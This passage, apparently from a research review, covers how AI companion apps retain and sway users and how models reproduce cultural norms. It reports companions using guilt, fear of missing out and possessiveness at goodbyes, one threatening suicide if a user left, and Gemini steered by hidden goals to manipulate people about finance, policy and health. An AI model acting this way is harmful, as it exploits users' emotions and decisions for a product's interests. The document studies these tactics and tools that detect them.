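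In a third experiment, 1,160 people talked to the companion for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. Appeals to fear of missing out kept both groups talking longer by about the same amount, so familiarity made no difference, at least over a few minutes. These appeals raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged.

Emotional neglect is a poor tactic for a company because it gained 26 seconds but raised people's intention to abandon the app by 24 points. Restraint gained more time, but it also made people more likely to say that the company deserved to be sued (37 points, compared with 17 for a plain goodbye). Fear of missing out did the company no measurable harm, even though participants rated it more manipulative than a plain goodbye. Commercial pressure might therefore discourage emotional neglect and restraint but not fear of missing out,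 the most effective tactic. However, participants gave these ratings after imagining an app and seeing one message, and someone who gets a fear-of-missing-out message every night may well tire of it.

### Young adults with romantic AI partners

The goodbye is one moment in a relationship that may last months. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) cites earlier research by De Freitas in which about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun such a relationship as young adults, with Replika, Character.AI and other systems. Six had a relationship with a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. Thirteen of the 16 shared parts of their chat histories.

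Several users described companions that claimed to need them. One man told his companion that he was tired of studying and asked how she was. She said she wondered whether he would stop talking to her once his life improved. A woman said that her companion asked every morning whether she really loved him, and that no answer satisfied him. Another woman's companion picked quarrels and blocked her. She used up her free daily messages winning him back and then had to pay for more.

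In the most serious case, a woman tried to end a relationship with a possessive companion on Character.AI, and it replied that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it was not a person, but the exchange left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour a relationship-based deceptive pattern, which they define as an interface pattern that exploits "the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interests instead of their own. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) had already used the term in a workshop paper in June. The term extends the older idea of a dark pattern, a design that tricks or pressures people, such as a decline button labelled "No, I like paying full price". Some relationship-based patterns, such as characters in children's apps who urge the child to do something, are older than today's chatbots.

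A sample of 16 people can show that companions do these things and how users experience them, but not how common the behaviour is. One suicide threat among 16 users does not mean that 6% of all users receive one, especially since Chen and Hiniker recruited partly from people who had posted publicly about their relationships, and participants chose which chats to share. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) also describes 16 young adults, but they appear to be the same people.

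The interviews are also weak evidence of what the companies intend. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions "are designed to hold on tightly to their users", but they studied conversations and users' accounts, not the companies' design decisions. Some of the companions' behaviour is hard to classify. One companion told a woman who wanted to meet more people that doing so might be good for her, and added that until then "you always have me". A lonely person could take that as encouragement or as a reason to stay in.

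Ruchika Joshi, Adinawa Adjagbodjou and Michal Luria at the Center for Democracy & Technology compiled a longer list of possible tricks. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* reports that they identified 37 dark patterns that apply to chatbots. According to the website Deceptive Patterns, they started from patterns already documented in other technologies and worked out which could carry over. The list therefore helps an auditor decide what to look for, but it contains no estimate of how often each pattern occurs.

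### Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies

The goodbye experiments measured whether people stayed, but it matters more whether manipulation changes their decisions. Akbulut and colleagues tested this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in total, one study for each combination of three topics (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance studies, for instance, they divided an imaginary 1,000 pounds or dollars between a steady fund and a risky one. The researchers then assigned them to one of three conditions:

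- **Explicit steering:** Gemini had a hidden goal, such as moving money into the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques.
- **Non-explicit steering:** Gemini had the same kind of goal, but its instructions did not mention those techniques and told it not to deceive people or make things up.
- **Flip cards:** There was no AI. Participants read cards with arguments that favoured one side.

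People gave their opinion again after at least five exchanges with Gemini or after reading the cards. They could then act on it, for example by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser or giving up part of a bonus payment. The table gives some of the results, with percentages calculated from the numbers of people in each group. "Changed sides" counts only people who began on the side opposite the one Gemini or the cards favoured.

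| Topic and outcome | Flip cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated part of a bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up part of a bonus to try a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

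Gemini had the largest effect in finance, where either kind of steering at least tripled the odds that people would change sides. It also made them more willing to stake real money on their decision. In the policy studies, it changed opinions and raised the share of people who signed a petition from 34% to about 40%, but the increase in donations could be due to chance.

In the health studies, Gemini did better than the cards only at getting people to change sides, and only with explicit steering. Without that steering, it was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions that people already held. Participants found Gemini repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to its script. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group.

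Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12. Indian participants were more likely to act on policy and health questions, for example by donating, although their existing opinions on those topics strengthened less. These results do not show that Indian participants were easier for an AI to manipulate, because the comparisons combined all the conditions, including the flip cards, and the policies, funds and bonuses varied by country. People in India may simply have been readier to sign and donate. The differences are still a good reason not to assume that a test in one country will predict results in another.

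### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

The researchers used a language model to check Gemini's messages in the policy studies for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and blaming an outside group. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of messages with explicit steering and 8.8% of messages without it. Yet explicit steering was barely more effective in those studies. Across all three topics, the two kinds of steering differed significantly in only 3 of 12 comparisons.

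One reason may be that a total count combines techniques with different effects. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are correlations, however, and people's reactions could have affected which techniques Gemini used. If it appealed to guilt mostly when people were already resisting, guilt would look ineffective even if it was slightly persuasive.

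The count is also imprecise. The language model agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but with ordinary human raters on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set. Experts agreed with the model more often than with those raters, but still not often, so the imprecision is partly due to people disagreeing about what counts as an appeal to fear.

A simpler explanation is that most of the persuasion was not manipulative. Gemini could argue, answer questions and give facts under both kinds of steering, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that much of the persuasion in political conversations comes from facts. Akbulut and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds, not whether they did so for bad reasons. They counted someone who moved money to the steady fund after understanding the risks the same as someone Gemini frightened into moving it. No participant talked to a version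 of Gemini without a hidden goal, so the studies cannot separate the effect of manipulation from that of having a conversation.

These results don't carry over directly to companions. The participants had no prior relationship with Gemini, they discussed impersonal topics, and the researchers list companionship and romance among the contexts that still need study. A guilt trip that irritates someone choosing a fund might work on a person who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

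### What produces the behaviour

De Freitas and colleagues say nobody yet knows why companions behave this way at goodbyes. Three explanations are plausible, and all may be partly right.

Companies have a financial motive to manipulate users, because companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, all of which grow when people stay. Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that such products turn intimacy into a commodity through emotionally manipulative design. The audit partly fits this account, since Flourish was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras and the only one with no manipulative replies. But the pattern does not hold among the other five, where Chai carried advertising and had the lowest rate of manipulation, while Replika carried none and had more than twice that rate. Flourish is also only one app, and it differs from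 the rest in too many ways to show that money is the cause.

As in the earlier engagement case, training that rewards replies people answer could teach a model to say "one more thing" without anyone asking for it. Training on people's approval explains the harsher tactics less convincingly. It would favour flattery and agreement, but a model trained only on approval should soon stop pretending to grab users' arms, unless users of role-play apps enjoy it.

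Imitation explains those cases better. Language models learn from human conversation and fiction, in which friends protest when someone leaves and jealous lovers try to stop them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the auditors talked to popular characters, some of which may have been designed to be possessive. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a character in a novel who has a mental illness. Replika's 31% is harder to explain this way, because the app offers a single supportive companion.

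Akbulut and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a system's goal can cause manipulation. They generated policy conversations in which a second language model played the user. Gemini used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its messages when explicitly steered to use them, in 22.3% when given only a hidden goal of persuading the user, and in 1.9% when its task was just to help the user decide. The persuasive goal was enough to make manipulation much more common, even with an instruction not to deceive. If a goal of keeping the user talking has a similar effect, a company could end up with manipulative companions without choosing any manipulative tactic. Nobody has tested this directly, but an experimenter could train two copies of one model, one to prolong conversations and one to have conversations that users are glad of a week later, and compare their replies to goodbyes.

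None of these studies isolates a social world model as the cause of manipulation. In the audit, each companion had seen only four messages from a new user. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, everyone in a group received the same prepared sentence, so the tactics worked without any information about the individual. Akbulut and colleagues changed Gemini's instructions but not its ability to predict people. Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants said they grew closer to companions that remembered details about them, but the interviews cannot show that memory made the companions more manipulative.

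Current companions can therefore manipulate people without the detailed modelling that Bariach worries about, though modelling might make them better at it. Some people reacted to the same reply with curiosity and others with anger, so a system that could predict the reaction could use each tactic only on the people it works on. Researchers could measure this effect by having one companion choose among the five replies using what it knows about the user, having another choose at random, and comparing how long people stay.

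### Telling users that the companion is an AI

Laws such as California's SB 243 rely heavily on telling users that they are talking to an AI, but these studies suggest that this does little against this kind of manipulation. De Freitas and colleagues told their participants they would be talking to an AI companion. The tactics still delayed them from leaving, and many were polite to the companion. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, "but I still feel that she exists".

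No study here compared people who knew with people who didn't, so disclosure may still help a little.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a shopping experiment in which a chatbot promoted sponsored products. Fewer than a quarter of participants noticed, and labelling the products "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the chatbot's persuasive effect.

### Warnings during the conversation

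Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a browser tool that monitors a user's conversation with a chatbot. A separate AI model checks each of the chatbot's messages for five dark patterns: flattery and agreement, favouring a brand, claiming human feelings or experiences, slipping in changes the user didn't ask for, and harmful advice. When it finds one, an animated dog alerts the user.

The researchers tested the tool with 150 people, each of whom planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that followed a manipulative script. One group had no help, two learned about dark patterns beforehand, and two received warnings as the patterns occurred. Within each pair, one group also had to respond to the tool's prompts, which the researchers hoped would make people think harder.

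Only immediate warnings that required no response made a statistically significant difference. People who got these warnings followed 53.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% for people who got no help. People who had to respond to the warnings followed 63.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Each group had only about 30 people, so the study might easily have missed smaller benefits.

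The warnings did not make people better at reporting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. They flagged flattery and agreement only 4% of the time and followed 77% of the recommendations that came with it. They flagged claims of human feelings or experiences 14% of the time, yet still followed 73% of those recommendations. The dog seems to have made people more cautious without teaching them to recognise manipulation. That caution would be less valuable if it also made them reject good advice.

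The test did not closely resemble talking to a companion. Rejecting a hotel recommendation is easier than ignoring a partner who claims to be lonely, and the tool's five categories do not include pressure to stay in a conversation. Another system, SHIELD, does look for companions' manipulative attempts to keep people talking, but its developers evaluated it on single invented exchanges, not with users. Both tools would also require people to agree to have their private conversations monitored. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a model with downloadable weights partly so that it might one day run on the user's own computer.

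### Limits on goodbyes and claimed needs

Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept a break-up gracefully, match the user's level of intimacy instead of always raising it, and stop ending every message with a question. They base these recommendations on the interviews and have not tested them.

After a plain reply to their goodbye, the baseline in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people left within about 16 seconds on average, compared with 42 to 98 seconds after manipulative replies. Flourish shows that an app can operate without these tactics. A rule requiring plain goodbyes would be easy to check, because an inspector could repeat the audit with new accounts, without needing the company's data or having to prove harm.

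A company could get round such a rule by applying the pressure at other times. The companion might raise an unfinished subject just before the user's usual bedtime, or send a message an hour after they leave. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants received notifications from a companion that acted jealous while she was visiting her boyfriend. Inspectors would therefore have to examine a whole evening's messages rather than just the last reply. The rule would also need an exception for goodbyes that suggest suicide, when a companion should keep the person talking and direct them to help.

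Companies would lose little user time by limiting companions' claims of need when users try to leave, since "I exist solely for you" gained the least extra time of the five tactics and put many people off the app. Such limits are harder to justify in stories that users have chosen. Someone may knowingly choose a jealous vampire boyfriend, for example. A sensible compromise would be to let the character act jealous within the story but drop the role as soon as the user wants to leave.

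It is less clear how much users would gain if companions also stopped claiming to have needs at other times. Avoiding relationship-seeking did not improve emotional health in Kirk and colleagues' trial. But the trial did not separately study people in love with a companion, and a morning demand for reassurance probably matters most to them.

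## Whose social norms a companion reproduces

A companion that asks its user every morning whether they still love it sets an example of how partners behave. Bariach's fifth premise is that companions, used at scale, favour some social norms over others. Companies may not intend to promote any particular norm, but a companion can't advise on a quarrel or decide how soon to use a pet name without following some group's expectations.

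### What people do and what they ought to do

Descriptive norms are shared expectations about what people do, and injunctive norms are shared expectations about what people ought to do. The two conflict in an office where nearly everyone answers email at midnight but thinks nobody should have to. A companion that modeled only the descriptive norm could correctly warn a new employee to expect midnight emails, but it would have no basis for predicting whether colleagues would blame the employee for ignoring them.

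Many norms apply only within a certain kind of relationship. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes four functions that a relationship may serve. Care means helping according to need, without expecting repayment. Exchange, which the paper calls transaction, means keeping track of benefits and repaying them. Hierarchy gives one person authority over the other. The fourth function is sexual intimacy, which the paper calls mating. The table gives typical expectations, based mostly on research in Western societies.

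| Relationship | Care | Exchange | Hierarchy | Sexual intimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close friends | Expected | Usually avoided | Not expected | Usually avoided |
| Boss and employee | Weaker | Expected | Expected | Ruled out |
| Spouses | Strongly expected | Usually avoided | Weak or rejected in egalitarian societies | Expected |

The same act can therefore be kind in one relationship and offensive in another. A friend who sends a bill for an evening of sympathy breaks a norm, but a therapist can charge for it. In surveys of Americans, the norms for each kind of relationship predicted moral judgements better than kinship, closeness or interdependence did. These norms vary between societies and over time. Neighbours in a rural Chinese farming community may help one another without keeping count, while neighbours in a city apartment block may owe each other very little. Doctors had much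 more authority over patients a few decades ago than they do now.

Earp and colleagues imagine a chatbot that refuses to discuss a user's loneliness and changes the subject. This refusal would be a serious failure in a wellness app but a reasonable limit for a maths tutor. A companion presents itself as a friend or partner, so users expect care from it, but they also have a commercial relationship with the company behind it. Parents who hire a nanny create a similar arrangement, but they care about the child for its own sake, while a company may care about a user only as long as the user is profitable.

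Earp and colleagues stress that their model describes what people expect of one another and does not show that those expectations are right. A companion could learn a community's norms perfectly and still need another basis for deciding whether to follow them.

### Why predictions depend on norms

A user tells a companion that he announced a decision at dinner and his teenage son said nothing. Whether the son is angry depends partly on what silence means in that family. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of sons would be angry about such a decision. In a family where people speak their minds, an angry son stays silent 60% of the time and a contented one 10%. The probability that a silent son is angry is then

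(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.72

In a family where children show respect by not answering back, a son might stay silent 90% of the time whether or not he is angry. His silence is then not evidence of anger, so the probability that he is angry stays at 30%. A companion that applied the norm of a family where silence suggests anger would advise the father to make peace with a son who was only being polite. Reading faces poses the same difficulty, since expressions also vary with culture.

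A companion can learn little about a user's family from the user's country. In *From Anger to Joy* (2025), researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.2 a nationality and asked how it would feel in various situations. The model predicted that an Indian who had a heated discussion with a spouse about a new house would feel frustration. Its explanation was that such discussions are common in India because of cultural and family expectations. A companion that reasoned this way could attribute the argument to Indian culture when the couple simply disagreed about the house.

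### How norms get into a companion

A companion's norms come first from the text its language model was trained on, which covers some norms better than others. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) found that models were fairly good at identifying which societies disapprove of kissing and flirting in a given situation, but poor at identifying which disapprove of talking or reading a newspaper. They suggest that people write more openly about differences over behaviour they consider vulgar. This explanation is tentative because they studied only 15 behaviours, but it makes sense that people would write less about norms they take for granted.

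The people who write example replies and rate the model's answers also influence which norms it reproduces. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) tested small open models before and after instruction tuning, which uses such material to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Each model had to choose between a local custom and a personal preference, such as waiting for an Indian host to begin or eating while the food was hot. Tuning made Llama more likely to favour the preference and Mistral much more likely to favour the custom. The study did not isolate the raters' effect, but it shows that instruction tuning can shift models in opposite directions.

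Some developers also train models on written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own replies according to a list of principles. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, notes that these principles encourage individual autonomy and suggests that this helps explain why Claude's advice is individualist. That can be only part of the explanation, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave almost equally individualist advice. Companies can also change the rules after a relationship has begun. Earp and colleagues describe how Replika stopped returning users' sexual advances after an update, which changed a basic norm of those relationships without the users' agreement.

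A companion's persona and marketing determine what kind of relationship it imitates. ChinaTalk's *Why America Builds AI Girlfriends and China Makes AI Boyfriends*, which draws on a scan of 110 companion platforms worldwide, argues that American companies use similar technology to Chinese ones but build mainly AI girlfriends, while Chinese companies build mainly AI boyfriends, because of differences in culture, regulation and politics. According to the article, the Chinese government sees companions as a threat to family formation and childbearing, while Americans worry more about children using them.

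Finally, users tell companions about themselves and correct them. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, work and politics. They measured how far apart answers were on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling GPT-5.4 which country the user came from moved its answers by 0.166, but brought them only 0.007 closer to those of people in that country. Asking it instead to predict how someone from the country would answer brought its answers 0.073 closer.

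GPT-5.4 therefore had more information about these countries than it used when told where the user was from. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a user who mentions being Egyptian has not asked for the average Egyptian's opinion. A correction such as "we don't talk to my grandmother like that" is much more informative than the user's nationality. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) tests whether models can learn from such experience, using 1,264 scenarios from five countries in which an AI agent achieves its goal only if it follows norms that its partner never states.

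### What values surveys show

Researchers often compare models with countries on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which has two dimensions. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and participation. In 2024 Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on the map and found them closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries, as described in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

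Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four from Chinese developers, all fell in the self-expression half. But their exact positions were unreliable, since changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. Friendly instructions, which a companion is likely to have, tended to move models further towards secular and self-expression values.

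For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The top line is the noise. It adds two kinds of variation in a model's answers: the variation when the researchers repeated the same question, and the variation when they reworded the instructions. The bottom line, σ_culture, is the signal, which is the variation between the models' average answers. The noise was larger than the signal in 49 of 117 cases (42%), which makes it hard to say that one model is more Western than another. This result is weaker evidence against a lean that the models share, because models that all leaned the same way would also have a small σ_culture.

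Models do much better when asked about a named country. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 40 countries. The models generally placed each country close to its position in the latest survey, though several years behind. They underestimated how much countries had changed and rarely reproduced cases where a country had moved in one direction and then back. A companion with this fault might give a young user advice that fits their country as it was when their parents were growing up.

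### Etiquette across countries

NormAd, a test from 2024, covers manners instead of broad values. A model reads about 2,600 short stories from 75 countries and judges whether each one follows local etiquette, breaks it or does neither (*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, 2025). An audit of the test, *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026), points out that the third label means the norm has no bearing on the story, not that people disagree about the norm. NormAd therefore can't show whether a model recognises that a custom is contested. A companion needs both norms between people, such as table manners, and norms for how an AI should talk to someone, but *Cultural Compass* (2026) notes that such tests often fail to separate the two.

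Eriksson and colleagues used a finer measure, based on a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours were in each of 10 situations. The models estimated each society's average rating. The researchers then checked how much these estimates differed between societies, and how well they identified which societies were more accepting.

| Model | Estimated differences, as a share of the real ones | Correlation with the real pattern |
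|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

The models understated the differences between societies by more than half, and often misidentified which were strict and which were relaxed. Asking in the local language helped only modestly. Asking GPT-5 specifically about students made almost no difference, which suggests that the mismatch did not arise because most of the survey's participants were students.

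When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to those they gave for the United States. For the fourth, the United States came second. These default answers were not especially close to what Americans said in the survey. When societies were ranked by how closely their survey answers matched the defaults, the United States came between 4th and 24th out of 90. The default answers therefore reflect the models' version of American norms, which differs somewhat from what Americans think.

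These results look worse than Daryani and colleagues' partly because the tasks differ. A position on the cultural map averages several answers about religion, authority and other subjects that scholars and journalists have discussed at length. Few people have written about whether Algerians or Saudis are more tolerant of someone laughing in a given place. A companion gets both kinds of question, but many of the quarrels people bring to it are about small matters of behaviour.

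### Advice about marriage and family

Jeripity Venkata gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, for users from ten countries. In one dilemma, a woman married for six months says her husband and both families expect her to give up her career. Two other AI models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

On average, the models' advice was 0.76 points more individualist than a benchmark based on the World Values Survey. The gap was about 1.8 points on both the question about the wife's career and the one about an arranged marriage. On whether to challenge a manager, the advice was slightly more deferential than the benchmark, by 0.26 points. GPT-5.4 (0.92) and Claude (0.89) had larger average gaps than Gemini (0.46).

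These gaps are rough, because the yardstick's scaling has probably exaggerated the differences between countries. It gives Japan the maximum score of 5.00 for acceptance of divorce and India the minimum of 1.00 for views on women's careers. If those scores were the limits of the survey's answer scales, every respondent in that country would have had to give the same extreme answer. The average scores for the advice don't depend on the yardstick.

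| User's country | Average score for the advice |
|---|---|
| Germany | 4.40 |
| None named (US baseline) | 4.23 |
| Nigeria | 3.78 |
| Japan | 3.50 |
| China | 3.50 |
| India | 3.05 |

All of these questions were in English, and except in the baseline the user stated their country. The advice was more individualist than balanced almost everywhere, but the models adjusted it to the user's country, and for Indian users it was close to the balanced midpoint of 3. Jeripity Venkata's conclusion that models give Western advice regardless of where someone lives is therefore too strong. The AI judges also knew the user's country, which may have affected their scores.

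Japan was the most individualist of the ten countries by the survey measure, yet the models gave Japanese users some of the least individualist advice. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to an outdated stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-oriented. The finding depends on the same survey measure, but it fits Daryani and colleagues' result that models lag behind cultural change.

Other tests suggest that models' cultural preferences are more specific than "Western". In *CCD-Bench* (2025), models choosing between legitimate options from different cultures tended to pick those typical of Nordic and Germanic countries. They usually justified their choices by citing future planning and achievement, and mentioned gender equality less than 3% of the time. All the prompts were in English, which may have strengthened the tendency.

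Borah and colleagues found that models also differ in whether they favor personal preferences or social customs. Llama and GPT-5.4-mini often favored personal preferences, while Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen mostly followed the custom. Mistral did so even when both people in the story preferred to ignore it. On average, the models were more accepting of personal preferences in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings than in South Asian, East Asian or Middle Eastern ones. Someone who wants to depart from custom may therefore get less support from a model because of where they live.

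None of these studies tested companion apps with their own personas. Ng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ExpressionCueLens*, came closer by comparing about 3,500 posts about AI companionship on Reddit and on XiaoHongShu, a Chinese social platform. They sorted the ways people described companions as human-like into ten categories. XiaoHongShu posts contained more expressions of emotion and vulnerability, while Reddit posts referred more often to time and to the companion having a body. This fits the idea that people in different cultures want different things from companions. But the two platforms attract different users, who may use different apps. The posts also show how people talk about companions in public rather than which norms the companions follow in private.

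### Whose norms should it follow?

Sara, an imaginary user, is in the position of the newly married woman in Jeripity Venkata's dilemma. She wants to keep her job, but her husband and both families expect a wife to obey. Her AI companion could follow her own norms, her community's norms, or principles its developer has published.

The best argument for following the user's norms is that Sara knows her own life. Norms also vary within countries, and Borah and colleagues' five-country study found that people agreed least when they judged situations in their own culture. A companion that relied on what Sara told it would make fewer mistakes than one that guessed from her nationality. This would also help people whose choices a Western model might question. Someone who wants an arranged marriage, for example, could get help choosing well instead of being told to marry for love.

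Following the user's norms works badly when they concern somebody else. If Sara's husband has the companion instead, and asks it how to make her resign, following his norms would help him control her. A less obvious difficulty arises if Sara herself says wives should obey and asks for help to stop resenting it. She may believe this sincerely, or she may have given up because nobody supported her. Her companion may also have shaped the belief, as Leila's companion shaped her preference for evenings at home.

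Local norms are easier to defend than the example of obedient wives suggests. Many of them, such as whether to take off one's shoes or who starts eating first, help people get along without burdening anyone much. A user who has just moved abroad may just want to learn them. Companions that followed local norms would also keep a few companies from exporting the customs of their home countries. People have to live with their relatives and neighbours, and a companion that ignores what those people think can give advice that sounds brave but works out badly.

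But in Sara's case this approach would make the companion side with her family against her. It is also unclear who her community is. Her husband's parents may expect obedience while her sisters and colleagues think it absurd, and a national average might hide a large difference between men and women. Even if a company decided whose opinion counts, current models would often get that opinion wrong. Borah and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.24 between models and the spread of human answers.

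If a company publishes its principles, users and critics can at least see what it has decided and argue about it. A rule that a companion must not help one adult control another would protect Sara whether she or her husband was the user. It would also protect her if her companion otherwise tended to agree with whatever its user said.

But the people who write the principles may treat the norms of their own society as neutral. Suppose a principle of personal autonomy leads the companion to tell Sara to refuse. If her husband then throws her out, she loses her home and perhaps her family, while the company loses nothing. Or suppose someone wants to turn down a job abroad so they can look after their ageing parents. A companion following the same principle could tell them that they owe their parents nothing, which would misread both the situation and the person.

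The three answers conflict less if a companion uses each for a different purpose. It needs the community's norms to predict how Sara's in-laws will react, and it can describe those norms without endorsing them. It needs her own norms to understand what she wants. Public principles can then limit what it will help anyone do to another person. On this view, the companion would tell Sara what she might lose by refusing, ask whether she would be safe, and help her with either decision, but it would not help her husband write an ultimatum.

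People who think wives should obey their husbands will still regard that last limit as foreign interference, and no procedure will make it neutral. But it imposes much less on users than telling them all how to live. Companies can't avoid the issue by leaving their companions unadjusted, because these already have default norms that users didn't choose and may not notice.

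## How a companion's norms could spread among people

A companion's default norms matter more if users adopt them and then apply them to other people. Bariach's fifth premise therefore requires norm amplification, which occurs when a system that favours a norm causes a larger share of people to express or accept it. A companion that only repeats what many people already believe is not enough.

### A toy model

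Suppose that 60% of people think you should tell a friend who has hurt you, and the other 40% think it is kinder to let it pass. Many of them ask a companion what to do. Let p be the share of people who favour speaking up, m the share of the companion's replies that recommend it, and s how far people move towards the replies in each round of use. Then

p(t+1) = p(t) + s(m − p(t))

After t rounds, this gives p(t) = m + (p(0) − m)(1 − s)ᵗ. The numbers are invented and only illustrate how amplification works. The table uses s = 0.05.

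| What the companion recommends | m | p after 10 rounds | p after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always speaking up, the majority view | 1 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Each view as often as people hold it | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mostly letting it pass | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

The companion that recommends each view as often as people hold it reproduces the norm. The one that always recommends speaking up amplifies the norm, even though each of its replies, on its own, accurately reflects what most people think. A company that tuned its companion to give the most popular answer would amplify the norm this way without preferring either norm.

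The model assumes that people never drift back to their old views, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of a chatbot's effect on political opinions had faded within months. If people also move a fraction r of the way back towards their starting point in each round, p settles at

(s × m + r × p(0)) / (s + r)

With s = 0.05 and r = 0.2, the companion that always recommends speaking up raises support from 60% to at most 68%. How long the effects last therefore matters as much as their initial size.

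A companion could instead agree with each user. It would tell the 60% to speak up and the 40% to let it pass, so p would stay at 0.6, but everyone might become more certain. If users start 70% sure and each round closes 5% of the remaining gap to complete certainty, they are 82% sure after ten rounds. A survey that recorded only which side people were on would show no change, though two friends on opposite sides might find it harder to make up.

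### Whether models vary less than people

Amplification requires m to differ from p, so researchers have to compare models' answers with people's. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) did this with 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday requests and prepared replies that expressed different values. To someone struggling with a loss, for example, one reply might offer the support of faith and another might say that healing takes time. Each participant chose their preferred replies to 20 requests, and 21 language models answered the same requests freely.

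People's choices spread across both dimensions of the cultural map described earlier, centred roughly on the balanced replies. Almost all of the models' English answers fell in the secular, self-expression quarter of the map, and only 41% of people had scores within the models' range. Some of the spread among people is probably due to chance, because each person answered only a third of the requests, but chance would not explain why all the models leaned the same way. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and security-minded answers.

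Another well-known result is weaker evidence than it first appeared. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed just two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver, and called this sameness an "Artificial Hivemind". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers and the weaver in 13.6%. Metaphors about time were also among the least varied of those for the 12 topics tested.

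More importantly for amplification, nobody had collected metaphors from people. If four in five people would also compare time to a river, the models are only repeating a cliché. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not establish the hivemind, not that it is a myth.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared models' revisions with people's. It used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, along with an expert's comments and each student's own revision. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revised the same first drafts using the same comments. The students made small changes in various directions, while the models made larger changes and all three moved the essays in a similar direction, even when told to make minimal edits. One student had written that the perks of self-driving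 cars did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

### Whether users adopt a system's style and opinions

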